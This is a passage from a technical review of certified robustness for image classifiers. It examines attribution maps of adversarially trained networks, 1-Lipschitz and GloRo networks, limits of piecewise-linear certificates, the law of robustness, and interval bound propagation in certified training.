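The boxes are imprecise too. They include background in their corners, and using them means counting everything outside as irrelevant, even the water under a boat. Wang acknowledges that an outline of the object would fit more closely, but he chose boxes because ImageNet already provides them and because he was more interested in how training changes the score than in its absolute value. This is reasonable for comparing standard and robust networks, because both are scored against the same boxes, but it doesn't resolve the problem with the signs, which depend on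 the network.

A low score could also be the fault of the attribution method. Wang defends his methods with two tests of faithfulness. The first adds random changes to the image and checks whether the attributions predict how the score changes. For very small changes, no method predicts better than the gradient. The second replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. If an attribution hardly changes, it cannot reflect what the network has learned. Earlier work found that saliency maps and integrated gradients pass this test, and Wang found that BIG does too.

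He therefore takes a noisy saliency map as evidence about the network, and he distrusts methods that produce tidy maps for a network that attacks can easily fool. The tests support him insofar as they show that the maps depend on what the network computes. But a map that accurately reflects the effect of small changes need not show what would happen if the object or the background were removed.

### Gradients at the image and at the decision boundary

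To explain why adversarial training would move attributions onto the object, Wang and colleagues start from a linear classifier. It has one flat decision boundary, and its gradient is perpendicular to that boundary everywhere, so a saliency map shows the most direct way to change the decision.

A ReLU network is linear only within small regions of input space, and its gradient changes abruptly between them. At a given image, the gradient is perpendicular to the boundary that would exist if the linear function in that image's region applied everywhere. The gradient may change before that boundary is reached, in which case the saliency map describes a boundary that doesn't exist. Wang and colleagues point out that multi-step attacks usually beat single-step ones, which would not happen if the first gradient already pointed to the nearest boundary.

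The problem is smaller if the gradient changes slowly. Suppose the gradient at any point around an image differs from the gradient at the image by at most c times the distance between them, and the nearest boundary point is a distance d away. Then the gradients at the image and at that boundary point differ by at most c·d.

This result follows directly from the definition of c, so its usefulness for robust networks depends on whether their c is small. Robustness does not guarantee a small c, because c limits how fast the slope changes, while a Lipschitz constant limits only the slope itself. A robust network's boundary is also further away, so the bound improves only if c shrinks by more than d grows.

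Wang measured the difference on ResNet-50 networks. The first column of figures below is the Euclidean distance between the gradient at the image and the gradient at the nearest boundary point the attacks found. The second is the distance between integrated gradients with a black baseline and BIG.

| Data and training | Gradient at image vs at boundary | Integrated gradients vs BIG |
|---|---|---|
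| CIFAR-10, standard | 59.96 | 31.22 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial, ℓ2 radius 0.5 | 1.23 | 2.73 |
| ImageNet, standard | 8.48 | 17.07 |
| ImageNet, adversarial, ℓ2 radius 3.0 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| ImageNet, adversarial, ℓ∞ radius 4/255 | 2.25 | 1.74 |
| ImageNet, adversarial, ℓ∞ radius 8/255 | 1.61 | 1.45 |

Adversarial training reduced the first distance by a factor of 49 on CIFAR-10 and by a factor of between 4 and 21 on ImageNet. Of the two ℓ∞ networks, the one with the larger training radius has the smaller distances, as the explanation predicts.

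The distances depend on the length of the gradients as well as their direction, however. If both gradients of the robust CIFAR-10 network had a length of 0.6, they could point in exactly opposite directions and still be only 1.2 apart. A distance of 59.96, on the other hand, is possible only if at least one gradient has a length of about 30 or more. The table thus shows that the standard network has much steeper slopes, but it doesn't establish that the robust network's gradient points more accurately at the boundary. The angle between the two gradients would show that. (The gradient at the boundary point is also that of the predicted class's score alone. The direction perpendicular to a boundary between two classes is the gradient of the difference between their scores.)

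Wang and colleagues also tested whether closeness to the boundary gradient correlates with better localisation. For saliency maps, the correlation was 0.46 with precision and −0.19 with recall. For integrated gradients, where they measured closeness to BIG, the correlations were 0.30 and 0.20. Even the highest correlation accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in precision, so the geometry can be only part of the explanation. The saliency map results slightly ease the worry about signs, because closeness there goes with better placement and not with more positive values inside the box.

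The same paper cites two other explanations. Ilyas and colleagues attribute the difference to standard networks' use of patterns that help with prediction but whose meaning can change under imperceptible perturbations. They say robust networks do not use these patterns. Etmann and colleagues observed that the gradients of robust networks resemble the input image. A gradient map that resembles the image will look sensible to a person, and it may score well only because the object has more contrast than its surroundings.

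Attributions can agree perfectly with the decision boundary and still fall outside the object. If a network recognises cats by the sofa, the most direct way to change its decision is to change the sofa, so an accurate attribution map will highlight the sofa.

### Provably robust networks

Wang's locality experiments use only standard and adversarially trained networks. In his chapter on GloRo Nets, he says he will compare their locality with that of empirically robust networks, but none of the six chapters of the thesis contains the comparison. GloRo Nets have much smaller Lipschitz constants than standard networks, and therefore shorter gradients. By the distance measure in the last table, a 1-Lipschitz score can never exceed 2, whatever features the network uses. A good result on that measure would therefore not be evidence that a provably robust network relies on the object.

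Wang does have a theoretical result for random smoothing of a network with a single layer of ReLU units, and one unit is enough to show the idea. The unit's gradient is its weight vector w where the unit is on and zero where it is off, with a sudden jump in between. Averaging the unit's output over Gaussian input noise with standard deviation σ changes the gradient to p·w, where p is the probability that the unit is on for a noisy input. As the input moves from the off side to the on side, p rises gradually from 0 to 1, by at most 0.4/σ per unit of distance. The gradient can therefore change by at most 1.6 times the length of w per unit of distance when σ = 0.25, and by at most 0.4 times when σ = 1.

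More noise therefore brings the gradient at the image closer to the gradient at the boundary. An attribution method called SmoothGrad computes the same averaged gradient, so a SmoothGrad map of an ordinary network is also a saliency map of its smoothed version.

The theorem does not cover deep networks, and for these Wang refers to the distances in the table, which come from adversarially trained networks without smoothing. The certificates of randomised smoothing are also based on a vote between classes, whereas this argument averages scores.

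A stronger result exists for one type of 1-Lipschitz network. Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022), in *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, study classifiers with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and a single score f whose sign determines the prediction. Since only one score can move, the certified radius is simply |f(x)|, with no division by √2. The training loss is

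mean of f over class −1 − mean of f over class +1 + α · mean of max(0, m − y·f(x)).

The first two terms push the average scores of the two classes apart. The last term, weighted by α, penalises images whose score is on the wrong side of zero or within m of it. For a 1-Lipschitz function, pushing the averages apart is equivalent to optimal transport, the problem of pairing the images of one class with those of the other so that the total distance between paired images is as small as possible.

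Serrurier and colleagues prove two properties of the function that minimises this loss. The gradient at an image lies along the line to its partner in the other class. And if the classes are a distance s apart and m is less than 2s, the point

x − f(x) · ∇f(x)

lies exactly on the decision boundary. The gradient has length 1, so this point is |f(x)| away from the image. The certificate rules out any closer adversarial example, which makes this the nearest one.

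In one dimension, put an image of class +1 at 0 and an image of class −1 at 2. The best score is f(x) = 1 − x, which is 1 at the first image and −1 at the second. The gradient is −1, so the formula gives 0 − 1·(−1) = 1, the midpoint. A second step of the same length reaches the partner image at 2.

For this ideal function, the gradient at the image shows exactly what, according to Wang's argument, it shows only approximately for other robust networks. A trained network only approximates the ideal, and real classes may overlap, although Serrurier and colleagues think the second property probably still holds in that case. They also cite earlier experiments in which attacks with many steps did no better on such networks than a single-step attack, whereas on standard networks the extra steps help.

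The gradient points towards a partner in the other class, which gives it a meaning that a direction to an arbitrary boundary would lack. When Serrurier and colleagues follow it far enough, a handwritten 0 turns into a 5 and a closed mouth opens. But the pairing minimises distance between pixel values, which has no connection to objects as such. If most cats in the data sat on sofas and most dogs on grass, the smallest pixel changes that turn one class into the other would probably alter the background as well.

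Whether the attributions fall on the object therefore has to be measured, even here. Serrurier and colleagues report that saliency maps from their networks did better on every measure they tested than several attribution methods applied to unconstrained networks. One measure, deletion, removes the pixels with the highest attributions and records how far accuracy drops. This tests what the network relies on more directly than comparing attributions with a box. They also report that their maps agree unusually closely with ClickMe, a data set that records which parts of about 200,000 ImageNet images matter to people. ClickMe avoids the main weakness of the boxes, because it distinguishes between parts of the same object.

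Serrurier and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of replacement pixels biases some of the automatic measures, and that an explanation can make sense to people without reflecting how the network decided. A comparison with unconstrained networks also cannot separate the effect of the Lipschitz limit from that of the transport loss, or show whether adversarial training would have done as well.

Wang's F1 score would be a poor measure for that last comparison. For the ideal function with f(x) > 0, the step from the nearest adversarial example to the image is f(x)·∇f(x), and the gradient is constant along it. BIG then gives each pixel f(x) times the square of its gradient, which is never negative, so recall is 1 for every image. If the box covers half the image, attributions spread evenly over the whole image still score 0.67. Only precision, which here is the share of the squared gradient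 inside the box, would give any information about the object.

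## Whether a limit on slope restricts the decision boundary

A 1-Lipschitz network has to keep its slope at or below 1 everywhere, even in parts of the input space where no photograph will ever lie. It is natural to suspect that this makes its decision boundary less flexible and costs accuracy. The suspicion rests on two premises and a conclusion:

- The certified radius at an input is the margin divided by the steepest slope anywhere (up to a constant factor), so a single steep place shrinks every certificate.
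- An accurate classifier has to be steep wherever two classes lie close together.
- A network with useful global certificates must therefore avoid steep places, and so cannot follow a detailed boundary.

An adversarially trained network would avoid this restriction, because it needs a moderate slope only near the data. In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) consider the restriction a misconception. They quote Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), who wrote that Lipschitz-based methods have "representational limitations". The first premise follows from the formula for the certified radius, so the argument depends on whether accuracy requires steep slopes.

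### Steep slopes and high scores

For a network with two classes, a single score f(x) and Lipschitz constant L, the certified radius is |f(x)| / L.

Three images might lie on a line, with a cat at 0, a dog at 0.2 and another cat at 2.2. If a network gives both cats a score of +1 and the dog a score of −1, and the score changes linearly between them, it falls by 2 over the first 0.2, so the slope there is 10. The second cat is 1.0 from the nearest decision boundary, at 1.2, but its global certificate is only 1/10 = 0.1.

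The same two boundaries, at 0.1 and 1.2, can also come from a score equal to the distance to the nearer boundary, positive on the cats' side and negative on the dog's. This score is called a signed distance function. Its slope never exceeds 1, and the three scores are 0.1, −0.1 and 1.0. Each certificate now equals the true distance to the boundary. Accuracy would require steep slopes only if the score had to be equally high at every image, and there is no such requirement.

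Béthune and colleagues also give a shorter argument that a limit on slope doesn't exclude any decision boundary an ordinary network can produce. Every ordinary network g has some Lipschitz constant L, and g/L is a 1-Lipschitz function with the same decision boundary, accuracy and resistance to attacks.

But rescaling doesn't improve the certificates, because the margin shrinks too. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021), which introduced GloRo Nets, reports an upper bound of 12 million on the constant of a standard CIFAR-10 network. Dividing the network's scores by that bound would shrink a margin of 10 to less than a millionth. Getting useful certificates requires changing the score between the images, as in the example with the cats and the dog.

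### Replacing local certificates with a global one

Leino and colleagues prove that such a change is always possible for a finite set of inputs. Let f be a classifier with two classes, S a finite set of inputs, and K(x, ε) the local Lipschitz constant of f within radius ε of x. Suppose the local constant is small enough to certify every input in S:

|f(x)| > ε · K(x, ε) for every x in S.

Then there is another classifier g, with global constant K, that predicts the same classes on S and satisfies

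|g(x)| > ε · K for every x in S.

The proof constructs g from the inputs in S alone:

- Since f is robust at every input in S, two inputs with different predictions are more than 2ε apart.
- Give every point in the input space the class of the nearest input in S. The boundary then consists of points that are equally far from two inputs of different classes, with no other input in S closer.
- Let g be the signed distance to this boundary, divided by ε. If two points lie on opposite sides, the line between them crosses the boundary, so their distances to it add up to no more than the length of the line. If they lie on the same side, their distances to it differ by at most that length. Either way, the slope of g is at most 1/ε.
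- A boundary point is more than ε away from its two nearest inputs, since these are more than 2ε apart. Every input in S is therefore more than ε from the boundary and has a score above 1 or below −1, which is enough for a certificate of radius ε.

The function in Yang and colleagues' theorem also has a limited slope everywhere, not just near the data, although they were interested in local constants.

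The theorem removes one supposed advantage of local bounds, but only by replacing the network f with a new classifier g, which agrees with f on S and may disagree with it anywhere else. If S is the training set, g is a nearest-neighbour classifier, and the theorem doesn't show how well it would classify new photographs. Leino and colleagues acknowledge that training may not find such functions, and that the computed upper bound on the constant may be too loose even when the true constant would be small enough.

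### Which boundaries a 1-Lipschitz network can express

Béthune and colleagues prove a similar result that does not require a finite set. If the two class regions are closed sets (sets that include their own edges) that don't overlap, within a bounded set of possible inputs, then a 1-Lipschitz function exists whose sign gives the correct class everywhere and whose gradient has length 1 almost everywhere. Such regions always have a gap between them, so this is again the case of separated data, and the boundary in the gap can be arbitrarily intricate.

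To illustrate this, they trained a 1-Lipschitz network on the signed distance to a Koch snowflake, a curve whose edges sprout ever smaller triangles. The network reproduced the fourth stage of the curve, with its many sharp points. They also trained a 1-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, with randomly assigned labels, and it reached 99.96% training accuracy. Fitting random labels requires an extremely irregular boundary, so the slope limit evidently didn't prevent one. But this result concerns only the network's predictions, and its certificates could be tiny.

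That a suitable function exists does not mean that a network of a given type can compute it, and here the activation function matters. Take the absolute value |x|, whose slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at 0. A network with one hidden layer can compute it from x and −x, but if each layer's constant must be at most 1, it has to divide both by √2 first. The last layer also has to divide by √2. With ReLU units, the result is

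(ReLU(x)/√2 + ReLU(−x)/√2) / √2 = |x| / 2.

The slope is only half of what the limit allows, so the certificates are half as large as they could be. ReLU discards part of the signal by setting one of the two values to 0. MaxMin, also called MinMax or GroupSort2, sorts each pair of values instead, which keeps both. It turns the pair (x/√2, −x/√2) into (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2). The last layer then subtracts the second value from the first and divides by √2, which gives exactly |x|, and its Lipschitz constant is again 1.

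Brau and colleagues report a proof by Anil, Lucas and Grosse that networks with sorting activations can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function. The proof uses the maximum norm and does not obviously carry over to the Euclidean norm. In practice, Leino and colleagues found that the certified accuracy of their GloRo Nets was several percentage points higher with MinMax than with ReLU.

However, 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks can also approximate every 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded set if they have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb proved this in 2025, according to Brau and colleagues. One such layer can compute the absolute value, since x + 2·ReLU(−x) equals |x|. These approximation results cover networks that output a single score. Brau and colleagues know of no equivalent for networks with a separate score for each class.

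### Corners in the boundary

Even if a network expresses the right boundary and its Lipschitz constant is known exactly, its certificates may be too small. Leino (2023), in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification*, demonstrates this with the function

f(x, y) = max(x, y),

classified by its sign. The negative class consists of the points where both coordinates are negative, so the boundary has a right-angled corner at the origin. The Euclidean Lipschitz constant is 1, and the certified radius is |f|.

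| Input | Score | Certified radius | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −2) | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, −2) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | √2 = 1.41 |
| (3, 4) | 4 | 4 | 5 |

At (−1, −2), the shortest way to the boundary is one unit to the right, and the certificate is exact. At (1, 1), the nearest boundary point is the corner, √2 away. The score cannot reflect this because it depends only on the larger coordinate. A local Lipschitz constant wouldn't help, since the slope close to (1, 1) is also 1. This may be one reason local bounds have raised the certified accuracy of trained networks so little.

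The signed distance function has the same boundary and gives (1, 1) the correct certificate of √2. Where both coordinates are positive, it equals √(x² + y²), and the points with a given score form a quarter circle around the corner. MaxMin and ReLU networks cannot produce a circular arc because they are piecewise linear, so their points with a given score form straight edges or flat faces.

Leino formalises this in two theorems. He calls a proof method complete for a class of functions if, for every decision boundary the class can express, some function in the class has that boundary and the method certifies exactly that function's robust inputs. Certification with an exact Lipschitz constant is complete for Lipschitz functions in general, but not for piecewise linear networks. Completeness in this sense doesn't contradict the NP-hardness of exact verification, because the developer may choose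 which function implements the boundary. The positive theorem is stronger than the one for GloRo Nets because it preserves the whole boundary and covers every input.

A piecewise linear network can still approximate the curve. The function

max(x, y, (x + y)/√2)

has the same boundary as max(x, y) and a slope of at most 1, and its score at (1, 1) is √2. The certificates in the positive quadrant are now at least 92% of the true distance, up from 71%. With seven evenly spaced directions instead of three, they would reach 99%.

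The gap between the certified radius and the true distance to the boundary grows with the dimension. For the maximum of d coordinates, a point whose coordinates are all 1 has a certified radius of 1 but lies √d from the boundary. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 numbers, the distance would be 55 times the certified radius. Leino considers the cube of width ε on the positive side of such a corner. None of its interior points can be certified at radius ε, but only those within ε of the corner are truly not robust at that radius. Those non-robust points fill 79% of the square in two dimensions, 52% of the cube in three, and 0.25% in ten. But these are shares of volume and don't show how many photographs lie near a corner of this kind.

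To test how much capacity a tight certificate needs, Leino generated two-dimensional data around the corner of the decision boundary, with the closest points of both classes exactly ε from the boundary. Two hidden MinMax units were enough to represent a boundary that made every point robust. But a network with 20 units could not certify all the points, and certifying nearly all of them took 200 units.

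The hundredfold increase is hard to apply to real networks. The closest points needed certificates equal to their true distance, so even 99% of that distance would have been too small. The networks were also trained rather than constructed by hand, so some of the extra units may have made training easier. A more general finding is that the smaller networks made the corner blunter. This made certificates possible but lost some of the correct boundary, so too little capacity for certification can lead to misclassified inputs.

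The corner problem is specific to the Euclidean norm. In the maximum norm, the distance from (1, 1) to the boundary is 1, because both coordinates can fall by 1 at the same time, so max(x, y) gives an exact certificate. Leino and colleagues found a different obstacle in that norm: the product of the layers' constants is too loose a bound on the network's slope.

### Slope and the number of parameters

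A theorem by Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, links slope to network size in another way. It concerns networks that fit n training examples with d numbers each, using p adjustable parameters. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the Lipschitz constant of such a network must be at least

√(n · d / p).

Fitting n data points takes about n parameters, but keeping the Lipschitz constant bounded as the dimension d grows takes about n·d. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, n·d is about 154 million.

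The theorem assumes isoperimetry, which means that a function with a low slope has nearly the same value on almost all inputs. More exactly, if the function has Lipschitz constant L, the probability that its value differs from its mean by t or more is at most 2·exp(−d·t² / (2cL²)), where c depends on the distribution. The labels must also contain noise that the network fits. Without such a condition the bound would be false, because a constant function, which has slope 0, can fit data whose labels are all identical.

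The formula comes from a counting argument. Under isoperimetry, the probability that any one function with constant L fits the noise in n labels is roughly exp(−n·d/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) different functions, so for one of them to fit, p must be at least about n·d/L². The argument works only if a small change to the parameters changes the function only slightly and the weights are not enormous, and the theorem assumes both.

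It is unclear whether photographs satisfy isoperimetry. Without this assumption, the bound in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) is only √(n/p). Because this bound lacks the factor d, it no longer requires more parameters than ordinary fitting does. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists another bound, by Wu and colleagues, of the order of n^(1/d) for any distribution on a bounded set. For CIFAR-10, this is 1.004, which is too small to matter. According to the same paper, Das and colleagues have extended laws of this type from squared error to the losses common in classification.

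The law limits the slope of the fitted function but not the shape of its decision boundary, because rescaling the function changes its slope without moving the boundary. Under the law, having enough parameters is necessary for a low slope but does not guarantee one. A low slope does not guarantee tight certificates either. The two-unit network in Leino's experiment had a Lipschitz constant of 1 and separated the data perfectly, but could not certify every point. Leino therefore regards the capacity for tight certificates as an additional requirement.

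### What the training loss rewards

Béthune and colleagues attribute much of the poor accuracy of 1-Lipschitz networks to the loss. For two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, the usual loss is

log(1 + exp(−τ · y · f(x))),

where τ, the temperature, is normally 1. An ordinary network can make this loss as small as it likes by raising its scores. A 1-Lipschitz network cannot, since its scores can't exceed the distance to the boundary.

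With τ = 1, raising the score of a safely classified image from 1.0 to 1.2 lowers the loss by 0.05. Correcting a misclassified image by moving its score from −0.05 to +0.05 lowers the loss by the same amount, so minimising the loss does not favour the correction. With τ = 20, the correction lowers the loss by 1, while raising the safe image's score lowers it by almost nothing.

After tuning such settings, Béthune and colleagues obtained 88.2% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images with a small 1-Lipschitz network. However, at the high temperatures that produce this gain, the loss no longer rewards wide margins, so certified accuracy falls. At the opposite extreme, as τ approaches 0, training maximises the average certificate, counting those of misclassified inputs as negative. Béthune and colleagues prove that the resulting classifier can be wrong almost half the time even when the classes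 don't overlap.

### Which cost limits present networks

A limit on slope could lower certified accuracy in three ways. The network may be unable to express the right boundary, it may express the boundary but only allow a loose certificate, or training may fail to find a suitable function even though one exists. For separated data, the theorems rule out the first problem for functions with a single score, and the approximation results suggest that large enough networks can come close to those functions, but the other two problems remain possible.

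The table divides the CIFAR-10 test images by the results for two networks at a Euclidean radius of 36/255. One is the GloRo Net of Leino and colleagues, who attacked it with projected gradient descent. The other is the larger LipNeXt network of Hu and colleagues (2026), for which no accuracy under attack is available.

| Share of test images | GloRo Net, 2021 | LipNeXt, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified without any change | 23.0% | 7.3% |
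| Correct, but the attack succeeds | 7.8% | unknown |
| Correct, the attack fails, no certificate | 10.8% | unknown |
| Correct and certified | 58.4% | 81.7% |

For the GloRo Net, loose certificates can account directly for at most 10.8 percentage points, and for less if a stronger attack would break some of those images. Leino and colleagues calculate that certified accuracy would rise to about 64% if the true Lipschitz constant equalled their lower bound, so even an exact constant could recover no more than about 6 of the 10.8 points. The remaining 5 or so must come from attacks that were too weak or from scores that don't track the distance to the boundary, as happens at a corner.

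Misclassified images are the larger problem for this network. A standard network with the same architecture misclassified 14.3%, so robust training added almost 9 points to the error rate. The slope limit alone probably doesn't explain the loss, since Béthune and colleagues reached 88.2% accuracy with a slope limit but less emphasis on margins. But given Leino's experiment with the corner, we can't attribute all of the loss to training either, because a network too small for tight certificates may lose accuracy instead.

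Recent gains from extra data show more clearly that training accounts for at least part of the shortfall. Brau and colleagues report that generated images have raised certified accuracy by up to 8 percentage points, and that Prach and Lampert found a gain of about 5% for each doubling of the training set. Extra images can only change which function training selects, because they don't change which functions a network can express or how tight its certificates are for a given function.

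The gains from size are harder to interpret, since more parameters help with both the boundary and the curves around its corners. LipNeXt has reduced the share of misclassified images to 7.3%, now below the 11.0% that it classifies correctly but cannot certify. Running a strong attack on those 11.0% would help to show what limits the network. If most of them withstand it, tightness has become the main limit on this network at this radius; otherwise, the boundary still runs too close to the data. Leino's proposal to replace piecewise linear activations with smooth ones suggests another test. If corners are the problem, a smooth network of the same size, trained on the same images, should certify more images.

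## What training with interval bounds does to a network

A global Lipschitz constant limits how fast the scores can change anywhere. Interval bound propagation (IBP) instead computes, for each score, a range that contains every value the score can take within a given radius of a single image. These ranges are often much too wide, yet *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* describes IBP as the method of choice for computing bounds during certified training.

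### From a range of pixels to a range of scores

IBP gives every number in the network a lower and an upper limit. At an ℓ∞ radius of ε, each pixel can lie anywhere between its value minus ε and its value plus ε. The method then goes through the network layer by layer:

- Suppose a layer multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix W and adds b. If the input ranges have midpoints μ and half-widths r, the output ranges have midpoints Wμ + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights.
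- ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so IBP applies it to the lower and the upper limit separately.

IBP can overestimate the range of the absolute value function, which a network can compute as |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). If x lies between −1 and 1, both units have the range 0 to 1, so IBP gives their sum the range 0 to 2. The true range is 0 to 1. The sum could reach 2 only if x were 1 and −1 at the same time, but IBP does not track that both units depend on the same x. If x lies between 0.5 and 1, the second unit stays at 0 and IBP returns the exact range, 0.5 to 1.

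For certification, IBP computes an upper limit uᵢ on the score of each wrong class i minus the score of the correct class. If every uᵢ is negative, the prediction is safe. Training puts the same limits into the usual loss:

loss = log(1 + sum of exp(uᵢ) over all wrong classes).

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the effect with a small network for two classes. The score difference never rises above −0.3, so the network is robust, but IBP gives an upper limit of 0.6. The true worst-case loss is 0.55, while training uses the loss computed from the IBP limit, which is 1.04. Training can reduce that loss by making the network more robust or by making its bounds tighter.

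A training step with IBP takes about twice as long as an ordinary one, according to *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), a benchmark that compares certified training methods under the same conditions. A step with a ten-step attack takes about eleven times as long as an ordinary step. Developers usually start IBP training at a radius of 0 and increase it gradually, because training at the full radius from the start is unstable.

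### Switching and cancellation

If no ReLU unit switches on or off inside the ball, the network is linear there. IBP training therefore favours networks that are close to linear around the training images. But IBP's bounds can be loose even for a linear function. Suppose two hidden units both equal x, and the output is their difference. The output is always 0, but if x lies between 0.5 and 1, IBP gives a range from −0.5 to 0.5.

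Mao and colleagues show that, in a network with two linear layers, IBP is exact for every input box if and only if no two paths through the hidden units from the same input to the same output have effects of opposite sign. With ten inputs, ten outputs and no zero weights, this condition leaves only 19 of the 100 signs in the combined weight matrix free. Mao and colleagues see this restriction as an explanation for the low accuracy of IBP-trained networks.

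Few networks meet the condition exactly, so they measure how close a network comes to it:

tightness = width of the smallest box that contains all true outputs / width of the box from IBP.

A tightness of 1 means IBP is exact. Two linear layers with random weights and 500 hidden units have a tightness of about 0.056, and tightness falls exponentially as layers are added. For ReLU networks, Mao and colleagues keep each unit in the state it has at the unaltered image, so their measure captures cancellation but not units changing state. In a small MNIST network, this simplification changed the result by at most 0.5% at radii up to the training radius of 0.05.

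The table gives their results for a four-layer network on CIFAR-10. SABR is a method that applies IBP to only part of the ball.

| Training and radius | Tightness | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2% | not reported |
| SABR, 2/255 | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| IBP, 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3% | not reported |
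| SABR, 8/255 | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| IBP, 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

For the adversarially trained network at 2/255, the IBP range is about 1,000 times as wide as the true range. IBP could hardly certify such a network even if it were perfectly robust, so low tightness is not evidence that adversarially trained networks are more sensitive near an input.

High tightness is not necessary for a proof either. COLT, an older method that attacks a network's intermediate layers during training, produced a tightness of only 0.009 at 2/255. Its published certified accuracy is 60.7%, more than 9 percentage points above that of the IBP-trained network. Proofs at such low tightness require a stronger verifier, which splits the problem into cases by whether a unit is on or off.

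The depth and width of the network also affect certified accuracy. With IBP training on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy on the training images peaked at seven layers and then fell, although deeper networks can represent more functions. Wider networks did better throughout. With SABR at 2/255, doubling the width raised certified accuracy on the test images from 62.84% to 63.28%.

### Switching and inactive units

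In the benchmark, Mao and colleagues also counted the units that switched when they added random noise to an image. They did this 50 times per image, changing no pixel by more than ε. On MNIST with ε = 0.1, the IBP-trained network had about a third as many switching units as one trained with EDAC, a recent adversarial method. Both had far fewer than a network with standard training.

This count is a lower limit, because noise may not switch a unit that an attack would. For the certified networks on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, IBP also gives an upper limit. Between 0.97% and 1.26% of the units can switch with plain IBP training, and between 1.53% and 3.42% with MTL-IBP, which combines IBP with attacks.

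For adversarially trained networks, the noise may miss many more units. Suppose a unit adds up 100 pixels with equal weight. An attack can change its input by 100ε, but this kind of noise typically changes it by about 7ε, because increases and decreases largely cancel. The threefold difference may therefore be too small. The roughly twelvefold difference that Han and Kim found may be too large, because their count appears to be based on computed ranges that can be too wide.

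Each unit that switches can add a fold to the loss surface, so networks with fewer such units should have a smoother loss near the data. This agrees with the observation that a single-step attack is often enough in certified training. It also suggests that saliency maps change little within the ball, since the gradient is constant wherever no unit switches. None of these studies measured whether the attributions fall on the object.

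Switching a unit off is another way to tighten the bounds. A unit that is off throughout the ball always outputs 0, so it adds no error, but it also contributes nothing to the decision. In standard networks, 43% of the units are active on an MNIST image and 36% on a CIFAR-10 image.

On MNIST at radius 0.1, MTL-IBP and another mixed method, TAPS, left fewer units active than plain IBP but gave higher accuracy, both with and without a certificate. At radius 0.3, these two methods kept more units active than at 0.1, whereas IBP did not. On CIFAR-10, none of the certified methods kept more units active at the larger radius, although the adversarial methods did. Mao and colleagues suspect that certified networks do not use enough of their capacity on CIFAR-10.

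The certified networks also failed on many of the same images. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, all six networks lacked a certificate for 2,350 of the 10,000 test images. If their failures were independent, the expected number would be 35. Mao and colleagues suggest that some images are intrinsically difficult. Some of the overlap may reflect images that all six networks misclassify, and the networks also share an architecture and all rely on IBP.

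### Corrupted images

Mao and colleagues tested the networks on MNIST-C and CIFAR-10-C, which contain images altered by blur, noise, changes in brightness and other corruptions. No network had seen these corruptions during training. They divided each network's accuracy on the corrupted images by its accuracy on the originals.

By this measure, certified training did better than standard training on most corruptions. Adversarial and certified training both helped against blur, noise and pixelation, but did worse than standard training when brightness or contrast changed across the whole image. One explanation is that both methods train for small changes to an image, whereas a change in brightness can change every pixel by far more than ε. On MNIST-C, certified training did better than adversarial training on images reduced to their edges, but worse on images with an added stripe.

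However, a better ratio doesn't mean that the certified network classifies more corrupted images correctly, because the ratio favours networks with low accuracy on the originals. On CIFAR-10, the MTL-IBP network trained at 8/255 classifies 54.28% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 91.27% for the standard network. Even if corruption didn't reduce the certified network's accuracy at all, the standard network would match it if it kept 60% of its own original accuracy.

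### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

If loose bounds restrict a network, training with tighter bounds should help. Convex relaxations provide them by enclosing the possible values of a unit in a simple shape. For a ReLU unit whose input z ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, the DeepZ relaxation uses two parallel lines:

λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ λ(z − l), with λ = u / (u − l).

In the example of |x| with x between −1 and 1, λ is 0.5. ReLU(x) then lies between 0.5x and 0.5x + 0.5, and ReLU(−x) lies between −0.5x and −0.5x + 0.5. When we add these bounds, x cancels out and the sum lies between 0 and 1, which is the exact range. The cancellation is possible because the linear bounds keep track of how both units depend on x, which interval bounds do not.

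Yet *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) found that none of the tighter relaxations it tested consistently outperformed IBP in training. The table shows results for a small convolutional network on MNIST at a radius of 0.3. The second column shows how much each relaxation could certify on one ordinary network, summed over a range of radii, so a higher number means tighter bounds. A relaxation is "sensitive" if its bounds can depend on the weights in a very complicated way.

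| Relaxation | Score on an ordinary network | Certified accuracy after training | Jumps | Sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | no | no |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | yes | no |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% | yes | yes |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | no | yes |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | yes | yes |

Jovanović and colleagues prove that the best weights for a strictly tighter relaxation give at least as much certified accuracy as the best weights for a looser one. For example, hBox is strictly tighter than IBP, so its lower certified accuracy must come from training failing to find the best weights. They propose jumps and sensitivity as the two causes of this failure.

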